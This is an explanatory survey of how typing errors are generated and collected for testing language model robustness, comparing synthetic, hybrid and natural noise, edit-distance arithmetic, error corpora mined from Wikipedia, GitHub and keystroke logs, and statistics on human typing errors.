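# Natural noise and synthetic character perturbations in tests of language model robustness

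## What natural, synthetic and adversarial typing noise are

In natural language processing, typing noise means misspellings and slips of the keys in the text a model receives. To test how typing noise affects a model, researchers score the model on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions with known answers), then add typing errors to the questions and score it again. The clean score minus the noisy score is the robustness gap. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, used a program to add roughly one typo per ten words. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the Qwen models they tested dropped from a little over 50 points to about 45.

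A loss of five points on text corrupted by a program is harder to interpret for real users. Unlike the program, people do not make errors at a preset rate or choose wrong letters at random. The benchmark overstates the trouble for users if the program's errors are harsher than theirs, and it may miss some of the trouble if people make errors that the program never makes.

### Where the errors come from

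The table lists seven sources in rough order of distance from real use. The clean sentence is "The design needs additional work before Friday". The altered versions are invented, although "additonal" appears in published lists of misspellings.

| Source | How the error gets into the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | The writer makes it, and it stays in that text | The desing needs additional work before Friday. |
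| Hybrid noise | A program copies a human error from a list into someone else's clean text | The design needs additonal work before Friday. |
| Elicited error | A participant makes it while retyping a given text | The design needs additional wrok before Friday. |
| Learned noise model | A program makes it, with probabilities estimated from human errors | The design needs additinal work before Friday. |
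| Keyboard-aware noise | A program follows the keyboard layout, for example by hitting a neighbouring key | The design needs additional wirk before Friday. |
| Uniform random noise | A program picks the place and the letter by lot | The design needs addiqional work before Friday. |
| Adversarial typo | A program searches for a change that makes a particular model fail | The design needs additional work before Frday. |

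Natural errors are the obvious test material, but they take a lot of work to collect, because someone has to find them, work out what the writer meant and supply the correct answers for the task. Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, call human-corrected authentic text the ideal, but say that covering many domains, tasks and languages this way would take an immense annotation effort. The other sources of errors are attempts to avoid that work.

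Hybrid noise is the easiest way to get human errors into a clean text. A program looks up each word in a list of known misspellings and, where the list has one, substitutes it. Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, built such lists from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays and called the result natural noise. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in their survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, class it separately as hybrid noise because the misspellings are real but their insertion is artificial. They keep the word "natural" for errors in the text where they occurred.

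Looking up misspellings in a list discards information about how people make them. The list records that somebody once wrote "additonal", but not how often people do so, in what sort of sentence, or how many times the same people spelled the word correctly. Belinkov and Bisk's program chose evenly among a word's listed misspellings, so rare ones appeared as often as common ones. It also replaced every word it could, which was 40 to 51 percent of the words in their test texts. That percentage measures how much of the vocabulary the lists cover, not how often people misspell words.

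Papers still use these terms inconsistently. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) used the same lookup but called the noise synthetic, because the errors appear outside their original context. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) still describes misspellings copied from Wikipedia's list as real human typos. Readers therefore have to check a paper's method to know what "natural noise" means in it.

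Elicited errors are also made by people, and they occur in the sentence being tested, but the typing conditions are unusual. Ravichander and colleagues asked three annotators to retype questions from a question-answering benchmark. The annotators could see the original question but not their own typing, so they could not correct it. Seeing the correct spelling also prevents most errors that come from not knowing how to spell a word. One retyped version of "What has a Lama determined to do?" begins "WHat" and contains "determied". The team's keyboard-aware program turned the same question into "Wjat has a Lsma determined yo do?", replacing one letter in each of three words with the letter on an adjacent key. It is debatable whether elicited errors are closer to real use than hybrid noise, which inserts real errors into sentences where they did not originally occur, because few people ever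 retype text this way.

A learned noise model keeps the error frequencies that a lookup loses. Shah and de Melo (2020), in *Correcting the Autocorrect*, used 39,171 pairs of typos and intended words collected from Twitter. They calculated the fraction of each letter's occurrences in which people replaced it, estimated which letters took its place, and did much the same for other kinds of error. Their program goes through a clean text and adds errors at each letter with those probabilities. Such a model is only as general as its data. *KeySense* (2026) describes one for people who type on a touchscreen with all ten fingers resting on the glass, which would not suit laptop users because a main cause of its errors is resting fingers setting off keys by accident.

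Keyboard-aware noise can be generated from a map of the keys, without any error data. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how models split text, lists four neighbours for the letter s (a, w, d and x), whereas uniform random noise could replace it with any of the other 25 letters. The map can't be applied directly to Chinese, because people type Chinese with an input method editor, software that converts Latin letters or other keystrokes into characters.

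Adversarial typos often look like other typos, but they are selected for their effect on the model. Sperduti and Moreo describe a widely used attack that first finds the words whose removal would change the model's output and then misspells them. People sometimes do something similar by hand, such as writing "cl0sed" for "closed" to get past a filter, but that is a deliberate disguise rather than an error.

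### Edits, edit distance and the number of possible typos

Most of the programs build their errors from four operations on letters. A deletion drops a letter ("wrk"), an insertion adds one ("worrk"), a replacement substitutes one letter for another ("wirk") and a swap exchanges two neighbours ("wrok"). Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one string into another. Two versions are in common use. Levenshtein distance has no swap, so "teh" is two edits from "the", while Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap as one edit. The textbook chapter *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses Damerau-Levenshtein distance, as do the counts below.

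An edit causes a non-word error if it produces a string that no dictionary contains, such as "teh" or "graffe", and a real-word error if it produces another valid word, such as "form" for "from" or "there" for "three". People also make real-word errors by confusing words that sound alike, such as "piece" and "peace". How an error is classified depends on the dictionary, since "thew" looks like a misspelling of "the" but is also a rare word for muscular strength.

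Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and a typo often breaks a familiar word into less familiar chunks. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, but is split into two, "you" and "neg", when misspelled as "youneg".

How many different typos can one edit make? Norvig (2007), in *How to Write a Spelling Corrector*, counted them for a word of n letters: n deletions, n − 1 swaps, 26n replacements and 26(n + 1) insertions. His 26n includes the cases where a letter replaces itself, so the number of replacements that change anything is 25n. The total is

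n + (n − 1) + 25n + 26(n + 1) = 53n + 25,

which for five letters gives 5 + 4 + 125 + 156 = 290. This is an upper limit. Inserting a second copy of a letter before or after the original gives the same string, and without those duplicates 285 are left. A word with a double letter, such as "hello", has fewer still. With two edits the numbers explode: Norvig's program finds 90,902 strings for "something", of which only four, the word itself included, are in its dictionary.

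"Random typo" is therefore an incomplete description of a method, because two programs can both choose typos at random and still make swaps at different rates. A program that draws evenly from the 290 strings will make a swap about once in 70 typos, because only four of the strings are swaps. A program that first picks one of the four operations with equal chances, and then the place and the letter, will make a swap once in four typos.

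### The same string from different sources

A single typo is not enough to tell which source it came from. The table lists "wirk" as keyboard-aware noise, but a hurried typist could also produce it, a list of misspellings could contain it, and a search for damaging typos could find it. Sperduti and Moreo say that any synthetic misspelling could plausibly occur naturally. They use the natural-synthetic split as a convenience for setting up experiments and do not claim that it sorts strings into two kinds. The sources differ in how often they produce each string, and on which words.

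Those frequencies are very uneven in human typing. Jurafsky and Martin use error counts from 1990 to estimate the probabilities of slips that produce the typo "acress". For a writer who means "actress", the chance of dropping the t after the c is about 117 in a million. The chance of typing e for o in "across" is about 9 in a million, and the chance of typing r for c in "access" is about 0.2 in a million. The most likely of these slips is about 560 times as probable as the least likely, whereas uniform random noise makes them almost equally probable.

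The effect on a test score is easy to write down. Let s(t) be the model's score on a clean text t, s(t′) its score on a corrupted version t′, and Q(t′ | t) the probability that a given source of noise turns t into t′. The expected robustness gap is then

G = Σ Q(t′ | t) × [s(t) − s(t′)],

summed over all corrupted versions. The bracket belongs to the model and is the same whoever made the typo. Only Q changes from source to source. Two sources that can produce exactly the same strings may therefore give quite different gaps, if one of them puts more of its probability on the strings that hurt. (An adversarial test looks for the largest bracket it can find and ignores Q.)

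### Converting between character rates and word rates

Papers report the noise rate, the share of text altered, sometimes in characters and sometimes in words, and the two rates can differ greatly for the same text. Suppose a program alters each character independently with probability p. A word of L letters stays unchanged with probability (1 − p)^L, so the share of altered words is 1 − (1 − p)^L. If p is 5 percent, about 23 percent of five-letter words and about 40 percent of ten-letter words are altered. Altering 10 percent of five-letter words takes a character rate of about 2.1 percent.

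Shah and de Melo measured the conversion on two collections of reviews, which allows a check of the formula.

| Characters altered | Words altered, by the formula for five letters | Words altered, Amazon food reviews | Words altered, IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75% | 17.4% | 15.73% | 15.75% |
| 7.5% | 32.3% | 28.66% | 27.27% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 48.27% | 42.07% |

The measured shares are somewhat lower than the formula gives. Real text contains many words shorter than five letters, and Shah and de Melo also ran the typos through a spelling corrector to make real-word errors, which may have restored some of the original words. The formula is still a reasonably good rule of thumb at low rates.

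It fails when errors are not independent. Ravichander and colleagues' keyboard-aware program changes one letter in each word it selects. Its questions had a character error rate of 4.11 percent and a word error rate of 23.93 percent, so the word error rate was nearly six times the character error rate. For the retyped questions, the rates were 1.78 and 7.42 percent, a ratio of about four. The ratio is probably lower because people's typing errors cluster, with two or three wrong characters in one word and none in the next several.

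Comparing noise rates can be misleading when they are measured in different units. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) changes one character in a given share of words, so its lowest rate, 5 percent, alters about one character in a hundred if words have five letters. A paper that corrupts 5 percent of characters could also accurately report "5 percent noise", but it damages more than four times as many words.

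### How a benchmark can differ from real use

A benchmark can have an unrealistic error rate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* alters up to 30 percent of words and Zhao and colleagues alter up to 70 percent, while the annotators who retyped questions without seeing their own typing got about 7 percent of words wrong. Náplava and colleagues concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. If that holds generally, a crude generator set to a realistic error rate would be enough. But they tested translation systems, parsers and BERT-sized models of 2021, so their conclusion may not apply to current language models.

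Synthetic noise can also differ from real typing in the kinds of errors it contains. It can have too few swapped letters, substitute letters from distant keys, or include hardly any errors that spell another real word, which random edits seldom produce in long words.

The errors can also fall on the wrong words. A program that picks words evenly is as likely to alter a nine-letter word as a four-letter one. Zhao and colleagues weight words by the square root of their length, which makes the longer word 1.5 times as likely to be altered. With a low independent error rate per character, it is about 2.25 times as likely. Zhao and colleagues also exempt numbers, so that a wrong answer cannot come from a changed quantity. *Unsure but Certain* left the numerals in its maths problems intact too, because it took its errors from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings, which includes no numerals.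 The problems therefore stayed solvable.

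## Error collections taken from edit histories and keystroke logs

Hybrid noise and learned noise models both need human errors, each paired with the word the writer meant. Researchers first gathered such pairs by hand from spelling tests and essays. Later they turned to edit histories, in which a newer version of a text corrects an older one, and to keystroke logs, which record typing key by key. Each source lacks some of the errors people make, so tests built on it lack them too.

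### Lists collected by hand

The web page *Corpora of misspellings for download*, from Birkbeck in London, offers four English lists. The largest has 36,133 misspellings of 6,136 words. Schoolchildren, university students and adult literacy students produced most of them, usually in handwriting. *Birkbeck spelling error corpus* (Mitton, 1980) describes the files behind this list, which include spelling tests from New York City schools in the 1930s and a short novel by a nine-year-old in Victorian England. Only one of the native speakers' files consists mainly of typing errors. It has about 380 misspellings from staff and students at Sheffield University, equal to about 1 percent of the list's size.

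The list is therefore much better evidence of how people misspell words they don't know than of how they mistype. It also leaves out frequencies, since each misspelling of a word appears once however many people made it. According to Birkbeck, some of the errors come from young children and very poor spellers attempting words far beyond their ability, one of whom wrote "o" for "accordingly". A lookup like Belinkov and Bisk's would insert "o" as often as any other misspelling of that word.

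A smaller file on the same page, with 1,791 misspellings by secondary-school children, avoids both problems. It gives the frequency of each error, and the children's passages are available with the errors left in. Collections of exam essays also keep the context. Flor, Fried and Rozovskaya (2019) marked 6,121 spelling errors in essays by learners of English. *Patterns of misspellings in L2 and L1 English* uses 3,000 GRE and TOEFL essays by native and non-native writers. The rate of misspelling fell as essay scores rose, and the severity of the misspellings depended on writing proficiency rather than on whether English was the writer's first language.

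### Mining corrections from Wikipedia

Wikipedia stores every version of every article, so its edit histories contain both spelling errors and their corrections. If one version has "dernrière" and the next has "dernière", no annotator has to guess what the writer meant. Most edits are not spelling corrections, however, and nearly all the work of building an error collection goes into finding the ones that are.

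Zesch (2012), in *Measuring Contextual Fitness Using Error Contexts Extracted from the Wikipedia Revision History*, looked for real-word errors such as "vices" for "voices", which are hard to find because a dictionary cannot flag them. The procedure had four steps:

1. Compare each version of an article with the next, sentence by sentence. Drop pairs of sentences that are identical, that differ in length by more than a few characters, or whose Jaro distance (a measure of how unlike two strings are) is above 0.05.
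2. Keep a pair only if the two sentences match in every word but one.
3. Drop the pair if the change looks like something other than the correction of a real-word error.
4. Read what is left and remove the remaining false finds by hand.

The third step has the most rules. Zesch dropped changes to numbers, words in capitals and parts of names, as well as changes only in capitalisation. The old word had to be fairly common on the web, since otherwise it might be an ordinary misspelling. The two words could not be forms of the same word, such as "car" and "cars", or close in meaning, such as "house" and "hut", because an editor who makes such a change is probably revising the content. The old word also could not be on a short list of function words, so errors like "there" for "their" probably never reached the dataset.

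Reading the remaining pairs by hand turned up vandalism, such as "comedy farts" for "comedy parts", and editors who had changed a correct word to a wrong one, such as "weight" to "wait". In a sentence about overcrowded English prisons in the 1780s, an editor had changed "goals" to "jail". The writer had almost certainly meant "gaols", the old spelling of "jails", and swapped two letters, but the edit history records an error of several letters. Zesch kept the pair because "jail" is a valid correction. This is reasonable for testing a spelling checker but misleading for studying how people mistype.

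The *RWSE Wikipedia Revision Dataset* (2012) contains 466 English and 200 German errors extracted from five million revisions in the two languages, or roughly one error per ten thousand revisions. It stores each error with its full sentence, the corrected sentence, and the article and revision identifiers, so anyone can check a doubtful case.

Wisniewski, Max and Yvon (2010), in *Recueil et analyse d'un corpus écologique de corrections orthographiques*, used looser rules and got far more. They started from WiCoPaCo, a collection of 408,817 small changes to 85,000 articles in French Wikipedia. A program had aligned the versions with the same method as the standard "diff" tool, kept changes of at most seven words and ignored edits by Wikipedia's correction bots. To get spelling corrections out of this, the team kept changes to a single word and looked up both versions in a spelling checker's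 dictionary:

- If only the new word was in the dictionary, they counted the old one as a non-word error, provided the two were fewer than six edits apart.
- If both words were in the dictionary, they counted the old one as a real-word error, provided the two were fewer than four edits apart. In a sample, words at a greater distance had usually been replaced outright.
- If the new word was not in the dictionary, they discarded the change.

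(The distance is Levenshtein distance, so a swap counts as two edits.) The result was about 72,500 non-word errors and 74,100 real-word errors.

Some of the words that editors corrected were not errors. The French spelling reform of 1990 allows "évènement", but Wikipedia's editors nearly always changed it to the older "événement", and at least 3 percent of the real-word corrections undo reformed spellings. A robustness test that inserted "évènement" as a typo would test the model on a correct word. Wisniewski and colleagues also point out that their filters exclude every error that joins two words or splits one.

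The French and English real-word collections have little in common beyond their origin. In the French set, the most frequent correction of a real-word error is adding a final s, the usual mark of the plural, but Zesch's rule about word forms excludes errors of that kind. Researchers have also collected errors from other European-language editions of Wikipedia. The *Error Corpus of Slovak CHIBY* (2019), for example, contains 573,689 sentences.

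### The GitHub Typo Corpus

Programmers usually attach a short message to each change they make, and messages such as "fix typo" help identify corrections. Hagiwara and Mita (2019), in *GitHub Typo Corpus*, searched for such messages on GitHub, a platform that hosts software projects along with their full edit histories. Each edit in their collection consists of a line of text before and after a change. They call an edit a typo if it corrects an error of spelling, grammar, punctuation or capitalisation without changing the meaning. This definition is much broader than the usual sense of "typo".

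| Step | What is left |
|---|---|
| Projects with recent proposals for changes, at least 50 stars (users' bookmarks), a size between 1 MB and 1 GB, and a permissive licence | 43,462 projects |
| Changes whose message contains "typo", unless they include more than ten edits | 685,377 edits |
| Edits in a human language, the same one before and after | 353,055 edits |
| Edits that a classifier labels as typos (English, Chinese and Japanese only) | 259,716 edits |

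The third step is necessary because most text on GitHub is program code. The fourth step only adds a label, so the published corpus still includes the edits that the classifier rejected.

Fluent speakers sorted 200 edits in each of the three languages by hand to build the classifier. About a third of the edits changed the meaning, even though the programmers had called the whole change a typo fix. One Chinese edit replaced "input" with "output". Code review, in which colleagues check each change, therefore doesn't guarantee that the edits fix real errors, although Hagiwara and Mita expected it to.

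The classifier uses only three facts about an edit: how much more predictable it makes the line for a language model, how large the change is relative to the line, and whether only numbers changed. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on examples held back from its training, 87.4 percent of the English edits it labelled as typos were typos, and it found 96.9 percent of the typos in the sample. At that precision, about 32,000 of the 255,056 English edits labelled as typos would not be typos. The precision figure is based on about 150 positive labels, so it has a margin of about five percentage points either way. The typos the classifier misses are probably atypical, because it favours small changes that make a line more predictable.

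Anyone who wants only typing errors from the corpus has to filter it further. Hagiwara and Mita ran an automatic tool over the hand-labelled English typos, and it classed 39 percent of the corrections as spelling. If that share holds throughout, the corpus has about 100,000 English spelling errors.

English accounts for 96 percent of all edits. The next most common languages are Chinese (3,991 edits), Japanese (1,716), Russian (1,600) and French (1,130). Part of the imbalance comes from searching for "typo", which is an English word. The limit of ten edits removes large clean-ups that have little to do with spelling, but it also removes corrections of documents full of errors, and therefore some of the worst spellers.

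### WikiTypo and the one-edit filter

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, wanted the same kind of error list for six languages, and built it with far simpler rules. Following earlier work on Japanese Wikipedia, they took random pages, collected the words that editors had removed and added, and kept a pair of words if it met three conditions:

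- The Levenshtein distance between the two words is exactly one.
- Neither word contains special characters.
- Both words have at least two characters.

The WikiTypo list, compiled by inspecting 320,000 pages, contains 15,000 typos in German, 14,900 in French, 9,370 in English, 8,200 in Spanish, 4,060 in Turkish and 3,300 in Hindi.

The three conditions do not take meaning into account, and the procedure as described includes no dictionary check or manual review. An editor who changes "has" to "had" or "colour" to "color" produces a pair that meets all three conditions, and so does a vandal who changes "parts" to "farts". The proportion of such pairs in WikiTypo is unknown, but Zesch's experience with much stricter rules suggests that there are more than a few.

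Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues then inserted the listed errors into clean test sentences, creating hybrid noise. They altered between 9 and 15 percent of words. For one of their three tasks, recognising names, they generated errors with a keyboard-aware program instead, because misspelled names are rare in the list. The reference to real-world noise in their title therefore does not fit that task.

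The one-edit condition excludes most unrelated word pairs, but it also excludes many real errors. The table gives examples from several collections.

| Written | Intended | Levenshtein edits | Kind of change | Example from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visable | visible | 1 | Wrong vowel | Baba and Suzuki (2012), in *How Are Spelling Errors Generated and Corrected?* |
| farts | parts | 1 | Vandalism | Zesch |
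| trys | tries | 2 | Misapplied spelling rule | Hagiwara and Mita |
| goals | gaols | 2 | Swapped letters | Zesch |
| sensibilisé | sensibiliser | 2 | Same sound in French | Wisniewski and colleagues |
| wait | weight | 3 | Same sound in English | Zesch |

A one-edit filter keeps the first two rows, including the vandalism, and drops the other four. People who spell by ear often get several letters wrong at once, because the same sound can be spelled quite differently within English or within French.

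WikiTypo cannot contain swapped letters, such as the familiar "teh" for "the", because its word pairs are one Levenshtein edit apart and a swap takes two edits. Damerau-Levenshtein distance counts a swap of adjacent letters as one edit, so using it would have allowed these errors.

Zesch's data allow a rough estimate of how many errors a limit of one edit excludes. The average distance was about 1.4 edits in both the English and the German set, though Zesch does not specify how a swap counts. Since every error is at least one edit, at most about 40 percent of the errors can involve two or more. The share would be about 40 percent if no error exceeded two edits, and at least about 20 percent if none exceeded three. These are all real-word errors, and the share among ordinary misspellings could be different.

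### What keystroke logs record

Edit histories contain only errors that were saved, while keystroke logs also contain errors that the writer erased. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked 168,960 volunteers to each copy 15 English sentences on a physical keyboard, and recorded when each key was pressed and released and which character it produced.

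Phones are harder to log because a web page often cannot detect which key the user touched. Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, gave 37,370 volunteers the same copying task on their own phones. They saved the contents of the text field at each key press and inferred the key from the change. If several characters changed at once after an ordinary key press and the text stayed about the same length, they counted the change as an autocorrection. They tested their rules on 15 people whose screens they had filmed. The rules found 32 of 34 real autocorrections but also labelled 11 other events as autocorrections, so about a quarter of those labels were wrong.

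In a copying task the intended word is known, because it is on the screen. Both teams measured the errors left in the final text as

uncorrected error rate = d(P, T) / max(|P|, |T|),

where P is the presented sentence, T is what the participant typed, d is Levenshtein distance and the bars stand for length in characters. A participant who copies a 40-character sentence perfectly except for "teh" gets 2/40, or 5 percent, because the swap counts twice.

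Errors that participants corrected can be found only in the keystroke log. Dhakal and colleagues used an existing program that reads the log and classifies each wrong character, whether or not the typist later erased it. The program could not process the full dataset, so their breakdown of error types covers only 783 of the 168,960 participants. The breakdown also leaves out corrections made by selecting text with the mouse, which the log could not track. Palin and colleagues did not report corrected errors because autocorrect and word prediction change several characters at a time, and the standard measures work only if each key press adds or removes one. They counted backspace presses instead.

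Free writing gives no target sentence, so the researcher has to infer the intended word. Baba and Suzuki did this for people who described photographs, or made up something for the person or animal in them to say, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They disabled the mouse and the arrow keys in the text box, which left backspace as the only way to correct anything. Suppose a participant types "misssp", presses backspace twice and types "pell":

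1. Removing the two erased characters gives the final word, "misspell", which Baba and Suzuki take as the intended one.
2. They compare "misssp" with the beginnings of that word ("miss", "missp", "misspe" and so on) and choose the closest, or the longest of the closest if there is a tie. Here it is "missp", one edit away.
3. They add the rest of the final word, "ell". This gives "missspell" as the word the participant would have produced without noticing the error.

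The method assumes that the writer had the same word in mind before and after pressing backspace. But people also use backspace when they change their minds, for example from "this" to "these". Baba and Suzuki kept only pairs that differ by at most two edits, which removes most changes of wording but also the larger misspellings. This left 44,104 English pairs and a smaller Japanese set.

For uncorrected errors, they took pairs from two websites' lists of misspellings, one of them Wikipedia's, rather than from the same participants' finished texts. Removing duplicates and pairs more than two edits apart left 10,608. Substituted letters were the most common type among the corrected errors, and missing letters were the most common in the lists. They conclude from this that a missing letter is harder to notice. That may be right, but the difference could have other causes, because different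 people wrote the two sets of errors, in different kinds of text, and one set is a compiled list. Dhakal and colleagues' log allows a cleaner comparison, since each participant's corrected and uncorrected errors come from the same sentences.

### Which errors each source lets through

Take a particular error e. Let m(e) be how often people make it, c(e) the chance that the writer fixes it before saving or sending the text, and n(e) the chance that an editor later notices and corrects it. Let f(e) be 1 if the pair passes the miner's filters and 0 if it does not. How often e turns up in each place is then proportional to the following:

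| Place | Frequency of error e |
|---|---|
| Finished text, as a model would receive it | m(e) × [1 − c(e)] |
| Corrections mined from an edit history | m(e) × [1 − c(e)] × n(e) × f(e) |
| Corrected errors in a keystroke log | m(e) × c(e) |

Edit histories therefore distort error frequencies through n and f. Suppose "recieve" and "form" for "from" are equally common in finished articles, and editors catch 90 percent of the first but only 30 percent of the second. The mined collection will then contain three times as many instances of "recieve". On GitHub, a correction is collected only if someone also wrote "typo" in the commit message.

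Corrected errors in a keystroke log show how fingers slip, but the writer removed them, so a model would never have received them. Baba and Suzuki's 44,104 pairs are useful for studying how typing goes wrong and for building correction software, but as benchmark noise they would over-represent the errors that people catch. The uncorrected errors in a log are closer to what a model receives, and unlike errors in edit histories, they can be collected even if no editor noticed them.

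In the largest logs, however, those errors come from people copying text. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing*, divide typing errors into slips of the finger, lapses of memory and mistakes from wrong or partial knowledge. People who can see the correct sentence rarely need to guess at a spelling, so copying logs contain many slips but few misspellings from ignorance. The instructions also affect how many errors people make. Dhakal's and Palin's teams asked for speed and accuracy, and Shi and colleagues note that people make more typos when they feel free to leave them in.

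Both teams took their sentences from emails and news text, and Dhakal and colleagues limited theirs to 70 characters and simple punctuation. Palin and colleagues report that 0.8 percent of words in the emails and 2.2 percent in the news text were outside a standard vocabulary, compared with over 20 percent on Twitter. The sentences contain very few names, slang words or technical terms, which people may well mistype more often.

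The volunteers were also unrepresentative of the public. They came from a typing-test website and were mostly young, and 72 percent of the desktop group had taken a typing course. More than half of those who started the desktop test did not finish, nor did about four in five of those who started the phone test. Both teams excluded anyone whose uncorrected error rate was above 25 percent. Palin and colleagues drew a smaller sample of 1,475 Americans that matched the country's population in age, gender and type of phone. Its uncorrected error rate was 2.25 percent, compared with 2.34 percent in the full group. This suggests that age and gender did not skew the result much, but the check could not remove self-selection, because everyone in the smaller sample had also chosen to take a typing test.

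Newer logs record people composing their own text. KLiCKe contains the keystrokes, cursor positions and text changes for 4,992 argumentative essays in English, and *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) reports replaying 4,781 of them exactly. *ScholaWrite* (2025) used a browser extension to log the writing of real research papers, but by only ten graduate students in computer science. Anyone using either log as a source of typing noise would first have to infer the intended words, as Baba and Suzuki did.

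Some groups barely appear in these collections. The phone study excluded people over 61. Shi and colleagues cite research in which people with Parkinson's disease made significantly more errors of several types. Their own benchmark includes older users and users with Parkinson's, but the large logs do not identify either group. Most of the evidence for languages other than English comes from Wikipedia. Wisniewski and colleagues suspect that its contributors are better educated and more comfortable with technology than French writers in general.

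The largest gap in these collections is everyday writing on phones, where people compose their own text with autocorrect on. Palin and colleagues describe two field studies, one with 30 participants and the other with 12, that used special keyboard apps to log this kind of writing.

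## What human spelling and typing errors look like in numbers

Some errors are slips of the finger. Someone who types "teh" usually knows how to spell "the". Other errors come from not knowing the spelling, as when someone writes "naturally" by its sound and gets "nacherly". According to Sperduti and Moreo, linguists make the same distinction, but they call a slip a "mistake" and keep the word "error" for gaps in knowledge. The difference matters for robustness tests because slips depend on the keyboard and the hands, while errors of knowledge depend on the language's sounds and how they are spelled, and random letter edits reflect none of these factors.

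It is often unclear what caused a misspelling. "Recieve" looks like a misremembered rule, but the left hand types e and the right hand types i, so a typist who knows the word could also strike them in the wrong order. Grudin (1982), in *Timing in Skilled Typing*, argues that swapped letters are errors of performance, or slips. This is more convincing for the skilled typists Grudin was writing about than for schoolchildren writing by hand.

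The mix of error types depends heavily on the task. People who copy a sentence from the screen make mostly slips. At the other extreme, Van Berkel and De Smedt (1988) played a recording of 123 Dutch surnames to ten people and asked them to write the names down. In 38 percent of cases, the spelling fitted the sound but was wrong. Ordinary writing falls between these extremes. Mitton (1987) studied 925 handwritten essays by high-school students and found that 44 percent of the 4,128 spelling errors involved words that sound alike.

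### How many edits an error takes

By the field's best-known figure, about 80 percent of misspelled words contain a single error, which puts them one Damerau-Levenshtein edit from the intended word. The figure comes from Damerau's *A technique for computer detection and correction of spelling errors* (1964), which describes a program built on the assumption that any word missing from its dictionary contains at most one such error.

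Later counts put the share of misspellings with a single error both above and below 80 percent. Pollock and Zamora (1984) collected over 50,000 non-word errors from 25 million words of scientific and scholarly text, and 94 percent of them were single errors. In Mitton's school essays the share was only 69 percent. The difference may be because the scientific text contained mostly slips, while many errors in the essays came from not knowing the spelling. *Spellcheckers* notes that the great majority of mistyped words have one single-letter error, but that a corrector limited to such errors would not find "poured" for "pord" in "Mother pord the tea".

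Synthetic noise matches this feature almost automatically. A program that makes one edit in each word it selects produces single errors only. If a program instead alters each character independently with probability p, the share of altered words of L letters that have exactly one altered character is

L × p × (1 − p)^(L − 1) / [1 − (1 − p)^L].

If each character is changed independently with a probability of 5 percent, 90 percent of corrupted five-letter words and 79 percent of corrupted ten-letter words contain exactly one error. Both shares are well within the human range, so a realistic share of single errors is weak evidence that the noise itself is realistic. Human and synthetic misspellings with more than one error are quite different in kind. Someone who writes "pord" for "poured" leaves out two letters but roughly preserves the sound, while two independent random edits usually change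 the pronunciation.

### Which operations people make

Dhakal and colleagues found that people typing on physical keyboards replaced 1.65 percent of characters, left out 0.80 percent and inserted 0.67 percent. These rates include errors that the typists later erased. Palin and colleagues studied typing on phones and counted only the errors left in the text, but found that the three error types ranked in the same order. The table converts the physical keyboard rates into shares.

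| Errors | Replaced letters | Missing letters | Extra letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop copying, all 783 typists analysed | 53% | 26% | 21% |
| The slow typists among them (below about 26 words per minute) | 64% | 22% | 14% |
| The fast typists among them (above about 78 words per minute) | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Phone copying, errors left in the text | 56% | 33% | 11% |

The phone shares are probably less exact than they look. Palin and colleagues give 55.6, 33.3 and 11.1 percent, which are five ninths, three ninths and one ninth, so they may have calculated the shares from heavily rounded rates. Neither team had a category for swaps, so the other columns include swaps.

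Studies from the typewriter era usually found extra letters to be the most common error. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, had six expert and eight novice typists copy about 60,000 characters of magazine articles. Most of the experts' errors were extra letters, made by hitting two adjacent keys at once, whereas most of the novices' errors were replacements. Skill seems to explain much of the disagreement with the modern figures. The older studies tested mainly professional typists, and in Dhakal and colleagues' data, replacements also made up a smaller share of faster typists' errors. Whether people had taken a typing course made much less difference than their speed. Dhakal and colleagues suggest that people replace letters when they type inconsistently and have a poor sense of where their fingers are.

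Missing letters make up a larger share of the errors people leave uncorrected than of the errors they make while typing. They were 34 percent of the errors in Pollock and Zamora's study and 33 percent of the uncorrected errors on phones, compared with 26 percent of the errors people made on desktop keyboards. This fits Baba and Suzuki's view that a missing letter is harder to notice than a wrong one, although the three groups also differ in text and device.

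How well random noise matches these shares again depends on how the program draws its typos. Only five of the 290 one-edit typos of a five-letter word are deletions, so a program that draws evenly from all 290 will leave out a letter in 1.7 percent of its typos, 15 to 20 times less often than people do. A program that first picks the operation, with equal chances, will leave out a letter in 25 percent of its typos, which is much closer to the human share.

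### Neighbouring keys and the two hands

When people type a wrong letter, they often hit a key next to the correct one. Grudin analysed a large collection of typewriter errors that Lessenberry compiled in 1928. In 43 percent of the cases where one letter replaced another, the typist struck the key immediately to the left or right of the correct one, and in another 15 percent, a neighbouring key in the same column.

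A program that replaces the letter d uniformly at random picks one of the 25 other letters. Two of them, s and f, are next to d in the same row, so the chance of picking a same-row neighbour is 2/25, or 8 percent. People made such substitutions more than five times as often. A letter at the end of a row, such as p, has only one such neighbour, so the chance is 4 percent. Adding d's column neighbours, e and c, raises the random chance to 4/25, or 16 percent, compared with 58 percent for Lessenberry's typists.

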